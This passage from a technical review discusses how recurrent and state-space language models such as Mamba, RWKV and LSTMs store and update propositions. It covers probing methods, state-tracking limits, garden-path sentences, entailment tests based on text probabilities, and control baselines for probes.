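$$H_t = \alpha_t H_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t^\top, \qquad y_t = H_t^\top C_t, \qquad \alpha_t = e^{\Delta_t A}$$

The vector $x_t$ is the content that the head takes from the current word. The head stores it along the direction $B_t$ and reads from the state along the direction $C_t$. $A$ is negative, so $\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1. A larger step size $\Delta_t$ makes the old state decay faster and gives the new content more weight. In gated linear-attention models, which use the same kind of update, $B_t$ is called the key, $x_t$ the value and $C_t$ the query.

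Once the current word has fixed these quantities, the new matrix is a linear function of the old one. This linearity allows training to process all the words of a text in parallel. The model as a whole is still non-linear, because non-linear functions connect each layer to the next.

Suppose that one head stores what Mike orders under a direction $b$ of length 1, and that $A = -1$. At "cola", the head adds the product of $b$ and a vector for cola to its matrix, with a step size of 1. Five unrelated words follow, each with a step size of 0.02. Each word multiplies the matrix by 0.98, so about 0.90 of the cola vector is left. If the head now reads from direction $b$, it outputs 0.90 times the cola vector. If it reads from a direction perpendicular to $b$, its output contains nothing about cola, so a probe on the output would miss the order at this word. The matrix still contains the order,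 and the head could retrieve it at a later word.

Now the text corrects itself with "no, water", and the head writes a vector for water under the same direction:

| Step size at "water" | Cola remaining | Water added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3 |

With the small step, the head later retrieves a mixture of both drinks. With the large step, it retrieves mostly water, but it has also lost 95% of everything else it had stored, because $\alpha_t$ is a single number for the whole matrix. To erase only the cola, the head would have to write its negative, which would require a lower layer to retrieve "cola" first.

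DeltaNet, a linear-attention model, builds this selective erasure into its update:

$$H_t = (I - \beta_t B_t B_t^\top) H_{t-1} + \beta_t B_t x_t^\top$$

If $B_t$ has length 1 and $\beta_t = 1$, the first term removes whatever the head has stored under $B_t$ and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. The head then replaces "cola" with "water" without affecting anything else.

Besides the matrices, Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 have to store the inputs of the last few words, because they mix these with each new word's input. Mamba-3 can do without this mixing, but its update includes a term for the previous word.

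### Where a probe can look

| Place | What it contains | What a probe there would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the current word | What the layers have computed for this word | Facts that no layer has retrieved at this word |
| Output of one layer's heads | What that layer has retrieved | Facts stored under other directions or in other layers |
| Matrices of one layer | What that layer has stored so far | Facts in other layers, and conclusions the model draws only after retrieval |
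| Matrices of all layers | Nearly all of the long-term memory | The recent inputs, and conclusions drawn after retrieval |

A linear probe that reads everything at once could easily fit chance patterns in its training data, because with three labels it would need more than 1.5 million weights for the 130-million-parameter Mamba. Some models combine Mamba layers with attention layers, which store separate information about earlier words that none of these places includes.

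Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, compared the vector at the current word with the state matrices in several Mamba models. They used a "Jacobian lens", which estimates how a small change at one point in the network would affect its final layer, averaged over 1,000 Wikipedia texts. The lens turns a vector or a state into a ranking of vocabulary words, without training on labelled examples. Wang and Reid then checked whether it gave a high rank to concepts that the model needed for its answer but that were not the answer. Their score is 1 if every such concept comes first in at least one layer, and 0 if none reaches the top 100.

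| Task (Mamba-2, 2.7 billion parameters) | Vector | Matrices | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that take two steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Order of operations in arithmetic | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |

One prompt is "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with". In one layer's state, "Seattle" ranks first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the vector at the current word, "Seattle" falls out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processes "its northern border", then returns at the last word. A probe on the vector alone would suggest that the model no longer stored the city. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, however, "May" appears in the vector near the end but never reaches the top 100 in the state, and the model still answers correctly.

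The choice of layers matters just as much. Wang and Reid had the models read lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words the lens ranked in its top five. Towards the end of the list, they found 0.3 words on average when they used only some of Mamba-1's layers, and 7.5 when they used 63. Failing to find a proposition in a few layers is therefore very weak evidence that the model has lost it.

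This lens finds words rather than propositions, so a high rank for "Seattle" could mean that the model treats the Space Needle as being in Seattle, or only that it associates the two. When Wang and Reid edited the activations to replace one concept with another, one of their methods often made the models output the new concept instead of the answer that follows from it. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) notes that research on the inner workings of language models has mostly focused on transformers. No published study appears to have probed the states of Mamba, RWKV or similar models word by word for entailed and excluded propositions.

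Anyone who tries this will need to condense the matrices carefully. Wagh and Singh averaged the 16 numbers that their model stores for each channel, and the resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction for every sentence, with an average cosine of 0.9999. A probe trained on these vectors to recognise ungrammatical sentences classified all 1,043 test sentences as grammatical, including the 322 that weren't. Probes on the layer's outputs did better. Wagh and Singh conclude that the state had become nearly constant.

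I doubt this is the whole explanation, because the same averages gave 79.0% accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews, close to the 80.5% from outputs at fixed points in the text. A constant input couldn't reach that accuracy. A cosine near 1 may only mean that the vectors share a large component. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, -1) have a cosine of 0.9998 but point in opposite directions once we subtract their mean. Averaging the 16 numbers also mixes the directions under which a layer stores different facts, so a probe on the full matrix might succeed where this one failed.

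### Predicting how people read

Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Revenge of the Fallen?*, compared Mamba and RWKV with transformers using only their next-word predictions. They chose the Pythia transformers because all three families were trained on the same text and came in similar sizes, from about 130 million to 3 billion parameters. They tested how well each word's surprisal predicted people's responses to it in 12 datasets.

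Six of the datasets measured the N400, the brain response that the Sentence Gestalt simulations also modelled. On all six, the best-fitting model was a Mamba or RWKV model, whereas earlier studies had nearly always found that transformers fit better than recurrent networks. The advantage was less clear when Michaelov and colleagues compared models that were equally good at predicting words, and the differences between architectures were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Results for reading times were mixed. On the two eye-tracking datasets, Pythia did at least as well as Mamba and RWKV at every size, and Mamba was significantly worse.

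A fixed-size state can thus support predictions that match human responses about as well as a transformer's do. RWKV-7 and Mamba-3, the successors to the versions compared, have new update rules, partly because the earlier versions were weak at keeping track of facts that change. These datasets don't measure that ability.

### Light switches and coins

If a light is off at the start of a story, each press of the switch changes "the light is on" from excluded to entailed or back. The simplest way to track this is to store +1 for "on" and -1 for "off" and multiply by -1 at each press. Mamba-2 can't do this because the factor that multiplies its state, $\alpha_t$, is always positive.

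Mamba-3 treats the numbers in its state as pairs and can rotate each pair by an angle that depends on the current word. A half turn changes the pair's sign, and a second half turn restores it. DeltaNet needs a smaller change to allow sign flips. Its update multiplies the content stored under $B_t$ by $1 - \beta_t$, so letting $\beta_t$ go up to 2 instead of 1 makes a factor of -1 possible.

Lahoti and colleagues tested these changes on artificial tasks, training the models on short sequences and testing them on longer ones. The first task is the light switch in abstract form. The other two are arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The scores are percentages, scaled so that guessing gives about 0:

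| Model | Odd or even | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 0.9 | 47.8 | 0.9 |
| Mamba-3 | 100 | 98.5 | 87.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet with negative factors | 100 | 99.3 | 93.5 |

The same problem occurs in language with nested negations, since each additional "it is false that" reverses the commitment. But real sentences rarely have more than two or three negations, and a model with many layers could learn these cases separately.

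Swaps are harder to track. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives an example in which five people each have a coin, and all the coins are dimes except Carl's. Then people trade coins. To know who ends up with the odd coin, a reader has to apply the trades in order. Merrill and colleagues prove that, if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, Mamba and its predecessor S4 can't do this for sequences of every length with a fixed number of layers.

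The argument is that a fixed number of parallel steps can compute these models' updates, however long the text is. According to the conjecture, no fixed number of such steps can track arbitrarily long sequences of swaps among five objects. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba*, reach the same result for Mamba with much higher numerical precision. A simple recurrent network does not have this limit, and in Merrill and colleagues' experiments it learned the task with a single layer.

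The limit is less severe for texts of ordinary length. In *Implicit Language Models are RNNs* (Schöne, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), Mamba-2 needed at least 16 layers to handle sequences of 32 rearrangements, and the same model failed on longer sequences. A Mamba-2 with 64 layers might therefore follow a few dozen trades, if training on ordinary text teaches it to.

It could matter which of those layers we probe. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that transformers trained on this task combine neighbouring rearrangements into groups that get longer from layer to layer, rather than applying them one by one. None of these studies tested whether Mamba works similarly. If it does, its lower layers would contain only the combined effect of the last few trades, and we could read the current owner of Carl's coin only from higher layers.

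Several newer designs can express this kind of tracking. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) names DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and PD-SSM, which update the state with richer matrices, and reports that such models clearly outperform transformers on a task involving rearrangements of five objects. *M²RNN* (2026) returns to a non-linear update but keeps a matrix as the state.

None of this makes the state larger. On a test of extracting details from documents, Mamba-3 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 23.4%, compared with 58.4% for a transformer of the same size. A model may therefore update a fact correctly but lose it before it is needed. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) points out that earlier studies showed when Mamba forgets but not what it forgets.

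### When a later word takes something back

To follow "Mike ordered cola, no, water", a model has to replace one fact with another. Zhou (2026), in *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, trained tiny Mamba-2 models on an artificial version of this task. Some symbols write a 0 or a 1, others do nothing, and the model has to report the current value when asked. The two-layer model got every test sequence of up to 50 symbols right and 99.05% of those with 51 to 100.

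Restoring an earlier fact is harder. Suppose Mike orders cola, changes his order to water, and then cancels the change. "Mike ordered cola" goes from entailed to excluded and back to entailed, so the model must have stored the cola order while water was the current one. Zhou added a symbol, UNDO, that cancels the last write and restores the value before it. The two-layer model was right on 98.55% of the short sequences and 87.35% of the longer ones. When Zhou made the short sequences harder by using eleven writes followed by ten UNDOs, accuracy fell to 41.10%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

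Zhou's explanation is that the model had learned to flip the current value at each UNDO. This often works in training, where UNDO is rare and there are only two values. But flipping can't fully explain the result, because ten flips bring the model back to the last value written, which would equal the first value half the time if the values were random.

Zhou also argues that the older values are still in the state and that the model fails to retrieve them. The evidence comes from altering parts of sequences the model had answered correctly, so it shows little about the failures. Probing the state for the correct older value after each UNDO could test the claim directly. If the probe found the value where the model's answer was wrong, the problem would be retrieval.

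After a correction, a state may still contain both the old drink and the new one, as in the mixture of 0.55 cola and 0.5 water. The training and test sentences for a commitment probe should therefore include corrections and cancellations, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting that "cola" occurred.

### Models that read the same word several times

Ouro, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, runs through all 48 of its layers four times for each word before it predicts the next. Researchers call such models looped. They are recurrent in depth, because each pass starts from the result of the previous pass on the same word. Mamba and RWKV instead pass a state from one word to the next, which makes them recurrent in time. Ouro is a transformer and can look back at earlier words, so it isn't a recurrent language model in the sense used here.

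A model can also be recurrent both from word to word and through repeated layers. Schöne and colleagues repeated the layers of Mamba-2 on each word until the output nearly stopped changing. The result of each pass helps set the update in the next, so the final state for one word depends non-linearly on the final state for the previous word, as in older recurrent networks. After training on sequences of 32 rearrangements, this model could handle sequences of up to 128.

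With looped models, we can test when information becomes readable while the model processes a single word. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained linear probes on Ouro to pick the best of several finished answers. Probes at layer 8 chose correctly 40% of the time on the first pass, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, compared with 28% by chance.

Kirin also tested whether Ouro's activations can be used to predict that an answer will be correct before the model states it. The questions were logic puzzles that asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown given a few facts and rules. A probe read the activations over the first 48 tokens (words or parts of words) of the model's reasoning. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the probe had a 0.758 probability of ranking the correct one higher. Ranking answers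 by the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words gave only 0.515.

The probe may have gained some of this advantage by detecting hard questions, which the model gets wrong more often. On a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin added facts about the question, such as the length of the required proof, to the surface features. The expanded features scored 0.681, almost the same as the 0.683 for the activations. Combining the two gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for this improvement ran from -0.006 to 0.109. According to Kirin, this comparison can't show how much of the probe's signal comes from difficulty.

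Question difficulty can't fully explain the probe's results, because the probe also distinguished between correct and wrong answers to the same question. It ranked the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs. However, a simple classifier given only the words did so in 75%. The probe also succeeded mainly where the wrong answer came sooner than the correct one, so it may have detected that the model was about to answer too quickly.

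Whether an answer will be correct is a different question from what the text entails. Kirin's puzzles also come close to testing entailment, since their three possible answers correspond to entailed, excluded and open. Kirin reports that the activations after 48 tokens also encode which option is correct. By then the model has read all the facts and rules and begun to reason about them, so this result doesn't show at which word of the puzzle the answer became readable.

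## Inferring commitments from next-word probabilities

Researchers who probe a Mamba model's state have to choose among hundreds of thousands of numbers, but they can avoid this by using only the model's next-word probabilities. If a model treats "Mike ordered cola" as settled, text that agrees with this should become more probable, and text that contradicts it less probable. Researchers can therefore give the model a prefix and compare the probabilities it assigns to a continuation of each kind.

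### A worked example

Suppose we compare "cola" and "water" as the next word after "Mike ordered cola. He drank his". The probabilities below are invented:

| Text so far | cola | water | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike sat down. He drank his | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Anna ordered cola. Mike drank his | 0.08 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Mike ordered cola. He drank his | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 |

The ratio of 10 in the last row is hard to interpret by itself, because "water" is a more common word than "cola" and people drink water more often. The first row measures both effects, and Mike's order raises the ratio to 60 times its value there.

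Much of this increase occurs because a model that has just read "cola" is more likely to produce the word again, whoever ordered it. In the text about Anna, the ratio is 2, so only the remaining factor of 5 depends on the order being Mike's. Researchers usually report such factors as logarithms, and the natural logarithm of 5 is 1.6 nats.

After these corrections, "water" still has a probability of 0.03. The waiter may have brought the wrong drink, or the writer may have made a mistake. Real text contains such cases, so contradictory continuations rarely have a probability near zero, and no fixed value separates exclusion from a strong expectation.

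### What the comparison can detect

If a recurrent model assigns different probabilities to the same continuation after two prefixes, its hidden states after those prefixes must differ, because identical states would produce identical predictions. The comparison also shows that this difference affects the model's output, which a successful probe can't show.

Equal next-word probabilities don't show that a model lacks a piece of information. A model may encode whether Mike has paid but use this only when a waiter runs after him three sentences later. Comparing the probabilities of drink words would not reveal it. If information in the model's state affects no later word, only a probe could reveal it.

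Longer continuations also make it harder to tell when the model ruled something out. By the time the model predicts the drink after "He drank his", it has read three more words, and it might have ruled out water only after reading them. Comparing single words directly after the prefix avoids this problem, but one word often represents a proposition poorly.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) illustrates the difficulty of inferring a model's reading of a sentence from the probability of a single next word. A comma following "After the politician signed the bill" implies that the politician signed the bill, while "was" makes the bill the subject of a new clause. Pythia-70M, a small transformer, gave the comma a higher probability. When Hanna and Mueller replaced "signed" with "arrived", which can't take an object,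 the comma and "was" became about equally probable, although only "was" is grammatical. They attribute this partly to how unnatural the sentence is without a comma after "arrived", and partly to measuring only "was" when many other words could continue the clause. Adding up the probabilities of all suitable continuations would be better, but there are too many to compute.

### Entailment from the probability of two sentences

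So far, a person has had to choose continuations that agree or disagree with a proposition. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that, under certain assumptions, a formula can use only the probabilities of texts to determine whether one sentence entails another.

Their simplest case assumes speakers who choose at random among all the true sentences, with stopping as one more option. Suppose Mike is equally likely to order cola, water or nothing, and the language has one sentence for each of these cases and a fourth, "Mike ordered something". If he ordered cola, the speaker has three options: "cola", "something" and stopping. Each has a probability of 1/3. The probabilities of two-sentence texts are then:

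| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| cola | cola | 1/27 |
| cola | something | 1/27 |
| something | something | 2/27 |
| something | cola | 1/27 |
| cola | water | 0 |

After "cola", the speaker is exactly as likely to say "something" as to repeat "cola", because both are true in the same remaining situations. A second sentence is as likely as a repetition of the first if and only if the first entails it. "Something" doesn't entail "cola", so the table gives 1/27 for "something" followed by "cola" and 2/27 for "something" repeated. A probability of zero indicates that the first sentence excludes the second.

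Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random. The main theorem therefore assumes speakers who follow principles described by the philosopher H. P. Grice: they prefer sentences that tell the listener something new, and they avoid long or complicated ones. For such speakers, $x$ entails $y$ if and only if

$$\frac{p(x, y)}{p(x, \text{end})} = \frac{p(y, y)}{p(y, \text{end})}$$

where $p(x, y)$ is the probability that a text begins with $x$ followed by $y$, and $p(x, \text{end})$ is the probability that it consists of $x$ alone. The right side measures how costly $y$ is to say, because repeating a sentence adds no information. If $x$ entails $y$, then saying $y$ after $x$ adds no information either, so the left side has the same value.

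Suppose speakers repeat "I have a cat" 0.02 times as often as they stop after saying it. If they also say it after "I have two cats" 0.02 times as often as they stop there, the two sides match and the test reports entailment. "One is orange" would be much more common after "I have two cats" than as a repetition of itself, because it adds something new. Taking logarithms turns the comparison into a score:

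$$\log p(x,y) - \log p(x,\text{end}) - \log p(y,y) + \log p(y,\text{end})$$

It is 0 for entailed sentences and, in the typical case, higher for new information.

The proof assumes that the language model assigns every text its exact probability, that speakers say only what they believe, and that listeners take in every sentence completely, so that repetition is never useful. An erratum to the paper also acknowledges a gap in the proof, because the score can be 0 even when $x$ doesn't entail $y$. Suppose $y$ is true in only 10% of the situations that $x$ allows, but in those situations speakers are ten times as likely to say it as a sentence that adds nothing. The average factor is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, which gives a score of 0.

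Estimating the probabilities is a bigger practical problem. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen calculate that getting a reliable result by counting would take a corpus of about $10^{10}$ sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about $10^{17}$ for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probabilities of texts that were not in its training data, but people so rarely repeat a sentence that training puts little pressure on the model to estimate $p(y, y)$, the probability of a sentence followed by itself, accurately. On an artificial language with three situations and seven expressions, scores from a simple statistical model were much closer to 0 for entailed pairs than for others.

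### On real text the test runs backwards

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the formula on English in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* They used four general collections of sentence pairs with human entailment labels, and five sets of their own for particular constructions. The probabilities came from transformers ranging from GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to Llama 2 (70 billion). To avoid picking a threshold, they measured how often the formula ranks a random entailed pair on the expected side of a random non-entailed pair.

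On all four general collections, the scores separated entailed pairs from the rest better than chance, but entailed pairs had higher scores, where the theory predicts lower ones. The result held with contradictions excluded, so the models gave entailed continuations more probability than the formula allows even compared with neutral ones. Models that predicted words better generally separated the pairs better. In Pythia-12B, the separation on three of the collections rose sharply after about a billion tokens of training.

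The results varied by construction, however. The reversed test worked for passives, for "all" and "some", and for sentences like "Liam baked a cake" after "Liam baked Noah a cake". The original test worked better for "and" and "or". For example, after "I saw James", the entailed "I saw James or Olivia" was improbable, as the theory predicts.

The problem is probably the assumption that people avoid redundancy. Merrill, Wu and colleagues searched books, Wikipedia, reviews, news and answers to questions for sentences entailed by the five sentences before them. After they removed errors by hand, the share of entailed sentences ranged from 0.24% on Wikipedia to 1.88% in one news collection. They reason that a speaker who avoids redundancy could almost always replace an entailed sentence with one that conveys at least 10 nats more information, and would be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely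 to choose the replacement. Entailed sentences should then make up less than 0.005% of text.

About 44% of the entailed sentences repeated something, and about 36% summarised or drew a conclusion. One reviewer, for example, describes at length what was wrong with some oysters and then calls them disappointing.

Repetition could help listeners who missed something the first time. If this caused the reversal, repeating the first sentence several times before testing the second should make the original direction work, because no listener would still need the reminder. But the reversed test worked even better with five copies of the first sentence. Adding the same amount of blank space helped almost as much, so the improvement probably came from the extra computation.

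Merrill, Wu and colleagues find explanations more promising. Details about the oysters make the conclusion easier to take in, so a speaker may give the details first and then state the conclusion. If $\Delta(x, y)$ is the effort that $x$ saves for $y$, the score becomes

$$E(x, y) + \Delta(x, y) - \Delta(y, y)$$

where $E(x, y)$ is the score without this effect. Suppose a conclusion has $E = 0$, its explanation saves 3 nats, and repeating it would save 1. Its score is 2. An unrelated sentence with $E = 1$, no saving from $x$ and the same saving from repetition scores 0, so the order has reversed.

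This might also explain "or". Seeing "James" doesn't prepare a reader for "Olivia", so there is little saving and the original direction stays the same. But the account doesn't specify how large the savings should be, so it is easy to fit to either result. Merrill, Wu and colleagues also allow that the models' errors could be responsible, since transformers tend to copy earlier text and may overestimate $p(y, y)$.

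The test's direction depends on the construction, which makes it hard to use for word-by-word readings. A high score for "Mike ordered something" after "Mike ordered cola" can't be interpreted without labelled examples of similar sentences. The success of the reversed test is still evidence that training transformers to predict the next word makes them sensitive to entailment.

### When meaning barely affects the next word

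Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also prove, more generally, that some formula can recover any semantic relation from text probabilities, as long as every difference in that relation changes the probability of at least one text. The proof does not establish how large the change must be for a network to learn it.

Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick (2021), in *AND does not mean OR*, tested this with logical formulas. "A and B" excludes that A is false, while "A or B" leaves it open, but the grammar lets "and" and "or" appear in exactly the same places. The artificial language had five interchangeable symbols for each of "and", "or" and "not", and 5,000 symbols for propositions. Small LSTMs and transformers learned to predict the next symbol from 100,000 formulas, which the researchers generated in four ways:

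| Training text | Rule for including a formula |
|---|---|
| Syntactic | It is grammatical |
| Truthful | It is also true in at least one situation |
| Informative | It is the shortest formula that is true in two chosen situations and false in two others |
| Grounded | It is truthful, and the truth values of its propositions follow it |

If a network had learned what the symbols mean, its vectors for the five versions of "and" should be more similar to one another than to those for "or". Traylor and colleagues took one symbol of each kind as an example and assigned every other symbol to the kind whose example had the most similar vector.

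All the networks separated "not" from "and" and "or", which is possible from grammar alone because "not" applies to one formula, while "and" and "or" join two. Only the smaller transformer, trained on the grounded text, separated "and" from "or" perfectly. The transformers did somewhat better on truthful formulas than on merely grammatical ones, but the LSTMs did not.

The truthful text may have offered little to learn from. Even the small LSTM trained without the truthfulness rule produced almost no contradictions. 87.7% of its formulas were grammatical, and the same percentage could be true. Its training formulas therefore probably contained few contradictions for the rule to remove. The separation was best with the grounded text, where the difference between "and" and "or" affected the next symbols.

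These vectors represent single symbols before the network combines them with anything else. Traylor and colleagues point out that the difference might appear later. An LSTM could have similar vectors for "and" and "or" and still reach different hidden states after "A and B" and "A or B", so this experiment doesn't rule out commitments in the hidden state.

### Sentences that mislead the reader

"While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" is a garden-path sentence, one whose opening suggests the wrong structure. Most readers first take "the deer" to be what the man hunted, then find at "ran" that it is the subject of a new clause. Such sentences let us test whether a model drops an earlier interpretation.

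In *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) measured the surprisal of individual words in recurrent models, whereas studies of comprehension networks used surprisal over situations. In "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped", "brought" looks like the main verb until "tripped" appears. Adding "who was" before "brought" prevents the misreading. Without those words, surprisal at "tripped" was 3.6 bits higher in an LSTM trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia, which makes the verb about 12 times less probable. The increase was 1.9 bits in an LSTM trained on about 800 million words, and only 0.3 bits in one trained on a million.

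Using "given" instead of "brought" makes the misleading structure ungrammatical from the start. Yet leaving out "who was" still made "tripped" significantly more surprising in both large LSTMs, which apparently treated the impossible structure as only less likely.

In other sentences, Futrell and colleagues lengthened the ambiguous part. The effect weakened in the Wikipedia model, which suggests that its state gradually lost the first interpretation. In people, the effect grows with length.

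For transformers, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, report that surprisal increases by about 4 bits in GPT-2. The increase is in the right direction but too small to account for how much people slow down. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) describes models that were trained further on garden-path sentences and whose surprisal then matches human slowdowns, even on new sentences. In either case, a spike at "ran" shows that the model expected something else, but not whether the first interpretation persists afterwards.

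### Asking what happened

Psychologists test whether a misreading persists by asking a question after the sentence, such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant asked people and transformers such questions in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025). People answered 95.4% of simple questions about the sentences correctly, but only 37.0% of those about the possible misreading. The best model in the study, o1-preview, reached 78%.

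These figures count "no" as correct, although the sentence leaves the question open, since the man may well have hunted the deer that ran away. Someone who answers "yes" might have kept the wrong structure or made a sensible guess. Putting the clauses in the other order ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted") removes the misleading opening, but this didn't significantly improve people's accuracy when the object was plausible, like the deer (p = 0.065). Replacing the deer with a child, an unlikely target for a hunter, made a much larger difference. Many of the "yes" answers therefore seem to be guesses based on plausibility.

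Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring word by word. They divided 24 sentences into five parts, asked the question after each part, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". None of their four transformers switched to "no" at the verb that reveals the structure. When a comma after "hunted" ruled out the misreading, LLaMA-2 still favoured "yes" at "the deer" and switched to "no" only later. The comma should already have settled the grammar, so the early "yes" may again come from plausibility or from a general preference for the word.

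A model's answers to questions about a sentence can depend on different parts of the network from those that predict the next word. Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, correctly answered 83.3% and 70.9% of the questions about two types of garden-path sentence. Hanna and Mueller compared the components of its activations that mattered for these answers with those that mattered for continuing the sentences. The overlap was 0% for one type and 0.2% for the other. Many of the components behind the answers simply promoted "yes" or "no".

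### Traces in the next sentence

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, measures how a garden-path sentence affects the next one, without asking the model questions. After the sentence about the deer, the model reads "While the nurse washed", and Ding compares the probabilities of "the baby," and ", the baby". The words are the same, but the nurse washes the baby in the first continuation, while "the baby" starts a new clause in the second.

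A missing comma in the first sentence could make the model leave out commas later, whatever it made of the deer. Ding therefore uses four versions of the first sentence, with "hunted" or with "slept", which can't take an object, and each with or without a comma. If $L$ is the log ratio of the two continuations after a given version, the effect of the abandoned interpretation is

$$(L_{\text{hunted}} - L_{\text{slept}}) - (L_{\text{hunted,}} - L_{\text{slept,}})$$

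where the second pair has the comma. The average over 22 transformers was 0.72 nats, which roughly doubles the odds that the baby is an object. This was 76% of the effect of a sentence in which the man really does hunt the deer.

Without these controls, the result can reverse. In an earlier experiment, people completed fragments like "While the nurse washed" with an object 33.6% of the time after a garden-path sentence and 29.1% after its version with a comma. Llama-3.1-70B used an object 17.6 percentage points less often after the garden-path sentence than after the comma version. Garden-path sentences had prompted some models to write more garden-path sentences, which made up as much as 29% of the completions.

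Models did not answer "yes" to the question about the deer more readily for sentences that showed a larger effect of this kind. In the ten models that could answer the control questions, the correlations between the two measures across sentences ranged from -0.30 to 0.15, although both measures were reliable. A "yes" therefore can't replace a test of what the model does with the interpretation later.

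Cao and Schuler (2025), in *Are Larger Language Models Better at Disambiguation?*, sampled completions of openings such as "The householder told the builder that he had arranged to pay that the bill", where "the bill" has to be the subject of a new clause. But larger transformers more often continued with something like "in two weeks", as if the householder were paying the bill. They were also more likely to ignore "that" as a typing error in "The householder had arranged to pay that the bill", which has no obvious grammatical completion. A model that detected the conflict and attributed it to a writing error would therefore produce the same completions as one that never dropped its first interpretation.

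A statement can also keep influencing a model's predictions after it is explicitly corrected. Ding found that eight of nine models gave Thursday 0.6 to 2.3 nats more support after "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday" than when the first sentence was about a dinner on Thursday. This influence isn't necessarily a remaining commitment to the old statement, because Monday can still be the more probable answer.

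In the garden-path sentences, Ding traced most of the influence to the activations at "the deer", which a transformer computes before "ran" and can still access afterwards. A recurrent model keeps only its current state, which it updates at least four more times before the sentence ends. The old interpretation can affect predictions about the nurse and the baby only if some trace of it survives every update. Ding's comparison needs only word probabilities, so researchers could run it unchanged on an LSTM or a Mamba model.

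## Does the commitment belong to the model or to the probe?

Suppose a recurrent network only counts the words it has read. Its state has one number for each word in the vocabulary, and reading a word adds 1 to that word's number. The network has learned nothing and performs no inference, but a linear probe on its state can still find every commitment in the small language of dogs and foxes, whose sentences consist of "no" or "some", "dog" or "fox", and "barked" or "slept".

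For "A dog barked", the probe can compute

$$s_{\text{entailed}} = n_{\text{some}} + n_{\text{dog}} + n_{\text{barked}} - 2.5, \qquad s_{\text{excluded}} = n_{\text{no}} + n_{\text{dog}} + n_{\text{barked}} - 2.5, \qquad s_{\text{open}} = 0$$

After "Some dog", the first two scores are negative, so the probe picks "open". The word "barked" raises the first score to 0.5, so the probe switches to "entailed" at the right word. Similar sums work for the other four propositions, so the probe gets all 120 labels in this language right. All the reasoning takes place in the probe, which has learned from labelled examples what these words entail together.

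Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a state preserves the text, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. The words determine what they entail, so a state that stores them always contains the answer in some form. We want to know whether the network itself has computed that answer.

### An untrained network

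Even a network with random weights mixes words in ways that a probe may be able to use. Researchers therefore run the same sentences through an untrained copy of the network and train a new probe on its states. If this probe does as well as the original, nothing the network learned explains the result.

*Revisiting Topic-Guided Language Models* includes this control for its LSTM language model. The topics came from two other models, TDLM and TopicRNN, with 100 topics each:

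| Source of topics and type of text | $R^2$, trained | $R^2$, untrained | Largest topic correct, trained | Largest topic correct, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDLM, news | 0.621 | 0.134 | 34.0% | 3.6% |
| TDLM, Wikipedia | 0.352 | 0.018 | 51.0% | 12.8% |
| TopicRNN, news | 0.232 | 0.022 | 21.0% | 7.5% |
| TopicRNN, Wikipedia | 0.067 | -0.010 | 20.8% | 19.7% |

In the first three rows, training clearly made the topics easier to read. In the last row, the probe finds the largest of 100 topics 20.8% of the time from the trained network and 19.7% of the time from the untrained one. Without the untrained network as a control, we could mistake the 20.8% for a result of training.

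But an untrained LSTM is also bad at remembering words. If its initial weights are small and its biases are zero, its forget gates are close to 0.5, so it loses about half of its memory at each word and has about a thousandth left after ten words. Training could therefore help a probe just by making the network remember words for longer. That might be enough for topics, because a few remembered words can reveal what an article is about.

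### The words alone

We can test for this by training the same type of probe on a list of the words and their positions. If this probe does as well as the one trained on the hidden state, the result gives no reason to think the state contains anything beyond the words. In the language of dogs and foxes, a probe trained on the words alone already scores perfectly, so no network could pass this control.

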